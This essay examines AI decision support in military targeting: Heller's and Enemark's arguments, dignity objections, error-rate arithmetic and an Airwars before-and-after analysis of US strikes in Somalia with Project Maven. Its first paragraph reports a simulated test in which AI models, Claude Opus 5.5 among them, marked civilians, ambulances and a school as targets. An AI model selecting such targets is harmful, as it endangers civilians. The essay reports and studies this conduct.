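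It is also unclear whether machines can identify people well enough. Leveringhaus writes that a weapon may very reliably tell a person from an object, but cannot currently determine accurately whether that person is a combatant. In late 2026, Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, tested models from eight companies in simulated attacks. Many regularly marked civilians, ambulances, surrendering soldiers or the school in Minab as military targets, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose the school more often than any other model. Anthropic replied that the test measured image recognition, not performance in real operations, and that such use breaks its rules. Error counts for models alone don't show that people would do better, and the people who approved the real strike on the school made the same mistake.

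Even accurate detection may not prevent a wrongful attack. In 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

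If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it and why. Enemark similarly argues in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* that a sensor can recognise the shape of a rifle without judging what kind of person is carrying it or for what purpose.

### Compared with which human?

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics unfairly compare these weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, is immune to negative emotions and reliably does what he has decided to do. Heller cites decades of psychological research to show that no such soldier exists, because biases, emotions and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially when they are in danger and unsure what is happening.

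Soldiers have also rarely had much freedom to deliberate. They follow orders, often under fire, and many of them kill people they can't see. More time doesn't always help either. On 1 April 2018, an American drone strike in Somalia hit a pickup truck carrying Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes the military's inquiry. A Special Operations task force had prepared for months. Its staff watched live video of everyone who got into the truck and logged when each "adult male" got in or out, but they mistook the woman and child for a man. Luul's brother, who drove past the truck that day, had seen them both in the passenger seat. The inquiry acknowledged the deaths and concluded that the staff had followed standard procedures.

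Heller's objection is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI takes away a freedom that soldiers used to enjoy, but it doesn't show that losing more of that freedom is harmless. Enemark adds that defenders of autonomous weapons tend to use human frailty as their benchmark and ignore people's potential to improve. By that benchmark, worse machines would become acceptable if soldiers began to behave worse. Soldiers can also improve, as they apparently did after the ethics training in Iraq.

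The comparison can also be unfair to people. Leveringhaus points out that much of the ethical debate assumes an idealised machine that can already tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. A fairer comparison for decision support would be between a tired officer with a file from analysts and the same officer with a file from the software. Twenty analysts will make different mistakes and may catch one another's, but a fault in one program can affect every officer who relies on it. If someone finds that fault, though, the army can correct it for everyone at once.

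### Do we owe the person killed a decision?

Some critics would object to killing by machine even if it led to fewer mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that robots should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, we owe a person a decision by someone who understands what killing him means and could have spared him. Leveringhaus's related argument about mercy concerns what the soldier can do more than what the victim can claim.

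Leveringhaus himself doubts that autonomous weapons are a special affront to dignity. Someone who programs a weapon to kill civilians violates their dignity, but so does someone who bombs them to frighten the enemy into surrender. Both acts are wrong because they attack civilians, whatever the weapon. The dignity argument is even harder to make for enemy soldiers, who have no moral claim against being attacked in combat.

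The answer depends largely on what makes killing in war permissible. Leveringhaus distinguishes one tradition in which this depends on the attacker's intentions from another in which it depends on whether the target has made himself liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat. If only the target's liability matters, deliberation is useful as a way of finding out whether he is liable, and a program that did this more accurately would be better. If the attacker's intentions matter too, accuracy can't be the only consideration.

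Suppose an army hits the wrong house in 10 strikes out of 100 with a careful human process, and in 5 out of 100 with an automated one. A family living near a target has good reason to prefer the automated process. A defender of the dignity argument can admit this and still think that something valuable has been lost. But dignity is then one consideration among several, and probably a minor one when the difference in deaths is large.

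The argument is much stronger for judgments that can't be checked for errors. A test can show whether a building was a command post, but not whether destroying it was worth the lives of three civilians. Software could halve the number of misidentified buildings, and an army could still kill more civilians around the correctly identified ones because its commanders had decided to accept more deaths.

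Human approval doesn't automatically meet this demand. If what matters is that somebody considered sparing a man, an officer who approved him as a target after 20 seconds did hardly more for him than a machine would have.

### Killing without passion

Arkin's argument also treats strong emotion as a major cause of atrocities. In "Crimes of Dispassion" (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz dispute that a lack of emotion makes killing more humane, pointing out that systematic killing has been part of some of the darkest episodes in history. They argue that autonomous weapons weaken restraint by encouraging people to place less value on the lives of those targeted and by eroding the moral agency of those who kill.

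The social psychologist Herbert Kelman argued in 1973 that people lose their inhibitions against violence when an authority approves it, when the work becomes routine and when they stop seeing the victims as fully human. An officer who approves forty names every morning doesn't have to feel anger or hatred toward the people on the list, and may think about them less as the weeks go by.

This is a good reply to the claim that emotionless killing is safe. It is weaker evidence that software will lead to atrocities, because the leaders responsible for the worst systematic killings wanted their victims dead, and an army that is trying to obey the law does not. In Somalia, President Trump also loosened the rules for strikes in March 2017, about nine months before the Maven software arrived. The software might still have made it easier to use the looser rules on a larger scale, or harder for officers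 to notice what those rules allowed.

### Fewer mistakes per strike, more mistakes overall

An army that makes fewer mistakes per strike can still make more mistakes in total. Suppose it carries out 100 strikes a month and 10 of them hit the wrong target. It then buys software that halves the error rate to 5% and speeds up targeting enough to allow 300 strikes a month. Now 15 strikes a month hit the wrong target. With the error rate halved, the total falls only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

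A defender of the software could reply that the army would have carried out 300 strikes anyway, and that 30 of them would have hit the wrong target under the old process, so the software prevented 15 mistakes. Whether the software did any good therefore depends on how many of the extra strikes happened because of it. Some might have happened without it, perhaps with worse intelligence or with artillery.

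The extra strikes may also save lives if they destroy rockets or end the war sooner. Enemark describes the opposite possibility, that machines reduce the harm in each incident but speed up attack and defence so much that conflicts escalate more often. He notes that claims about future outcomes are hard to substantiate, and this applies to both possibilities. But a commander has more than two minutes to decide whether to triple the number of strikes, so she can ask beforehand whether the 200 extra strikes are worth five more mistakes a month.

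### Somalia before and after Maven

In an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published jointly in November 2026, the journalist Namir Shabibi compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The developers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the country should have been a fairly favourable place to use them.

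Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the analysis, gives the counts. The last row of the table is calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

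The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher average number of deaths per strike. To keep the total at 25, the military would have had to cut deaths per strike by almost 60%.

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that introducing AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That fairly describes the figures, but they don't show that AI increased harm either. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153. If the true risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

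The campaign also changed in other ways, as Shabibi acknowledges. Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and the government relaxed the rule that strikes there required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Approval moved further down the chain of command, and the military relied more on private contractors. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that for most of the Obama presidency, US forces could attack suspected members of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, only if they judged them a threat to the United States. Under the new directive, they could attack anyone they deemed a member.

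Maven's effect is especially hard to isolate because the looser rules applied for about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. Amnesty International counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to Mail & Guardian. Strikes had therefore more than doubled before Maven could have had much effect.

A separate investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism linked the civilian toll of US and coalition air operations to the rules for authorising strikes and the amount of harm commanders may accept, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. It reviewed 884 operations in four countries between 2007 and May 2025. It also used Airwars' records, so any errors in those would affect both analyses.

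Airwars compiles its Somalia records from news reports, military statements, social media and documents released under freedom of information law. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) uses 329 likely US strikes on al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda from these records. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had claimed 245 of them. For the others, an article on the Somali news site Hiiraan Online explains that broad criteria help to catch covert American strikes but risk blaming the United States for attacks by other forces. Such errors would distort the before-and-after comparison mainly if the share of wrongly attributed strikes changed around the time Maven arrived.

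The analysis could also have missed a benefit. If the looser rules alone would have doubled the deaths per strike, software that held the rise to a third would have saved many lives, and the table would look the same. To find out, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and Shabibi writes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" without that information.

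Even a clear result would be about early software. According to Manson, the first Maven models sometimes detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain, and occasionally less than 10%. She doesn't apply these figures to Somalia specifically, but they are a reason for caution in using results from 2018 to judge the system the military used against Iran.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians, but offered no figures. The published analysis contains no Pentagon response. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that AFRICOM had earlier said more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, while Amnesty alleged 14 deaths in five of them. If AFRICOM had been right, the software would have had no deaths to prevent, but the Pentagon's own inquiry acknowledged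 the deaths of Luul and Mariam. AFRICOM has since revised some of its findings, as UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reports.

The evidence that AI spares civilians is mostly anecdotal. The computer on the Vincennes had identified the airliner correctly, and Maven's new checks have reportedly caught some anomalies since Minab. Better evidence would have to come from armed forces, which know when they used the software and what they hit. But the US military's Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, although it announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 up to the end of November (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).
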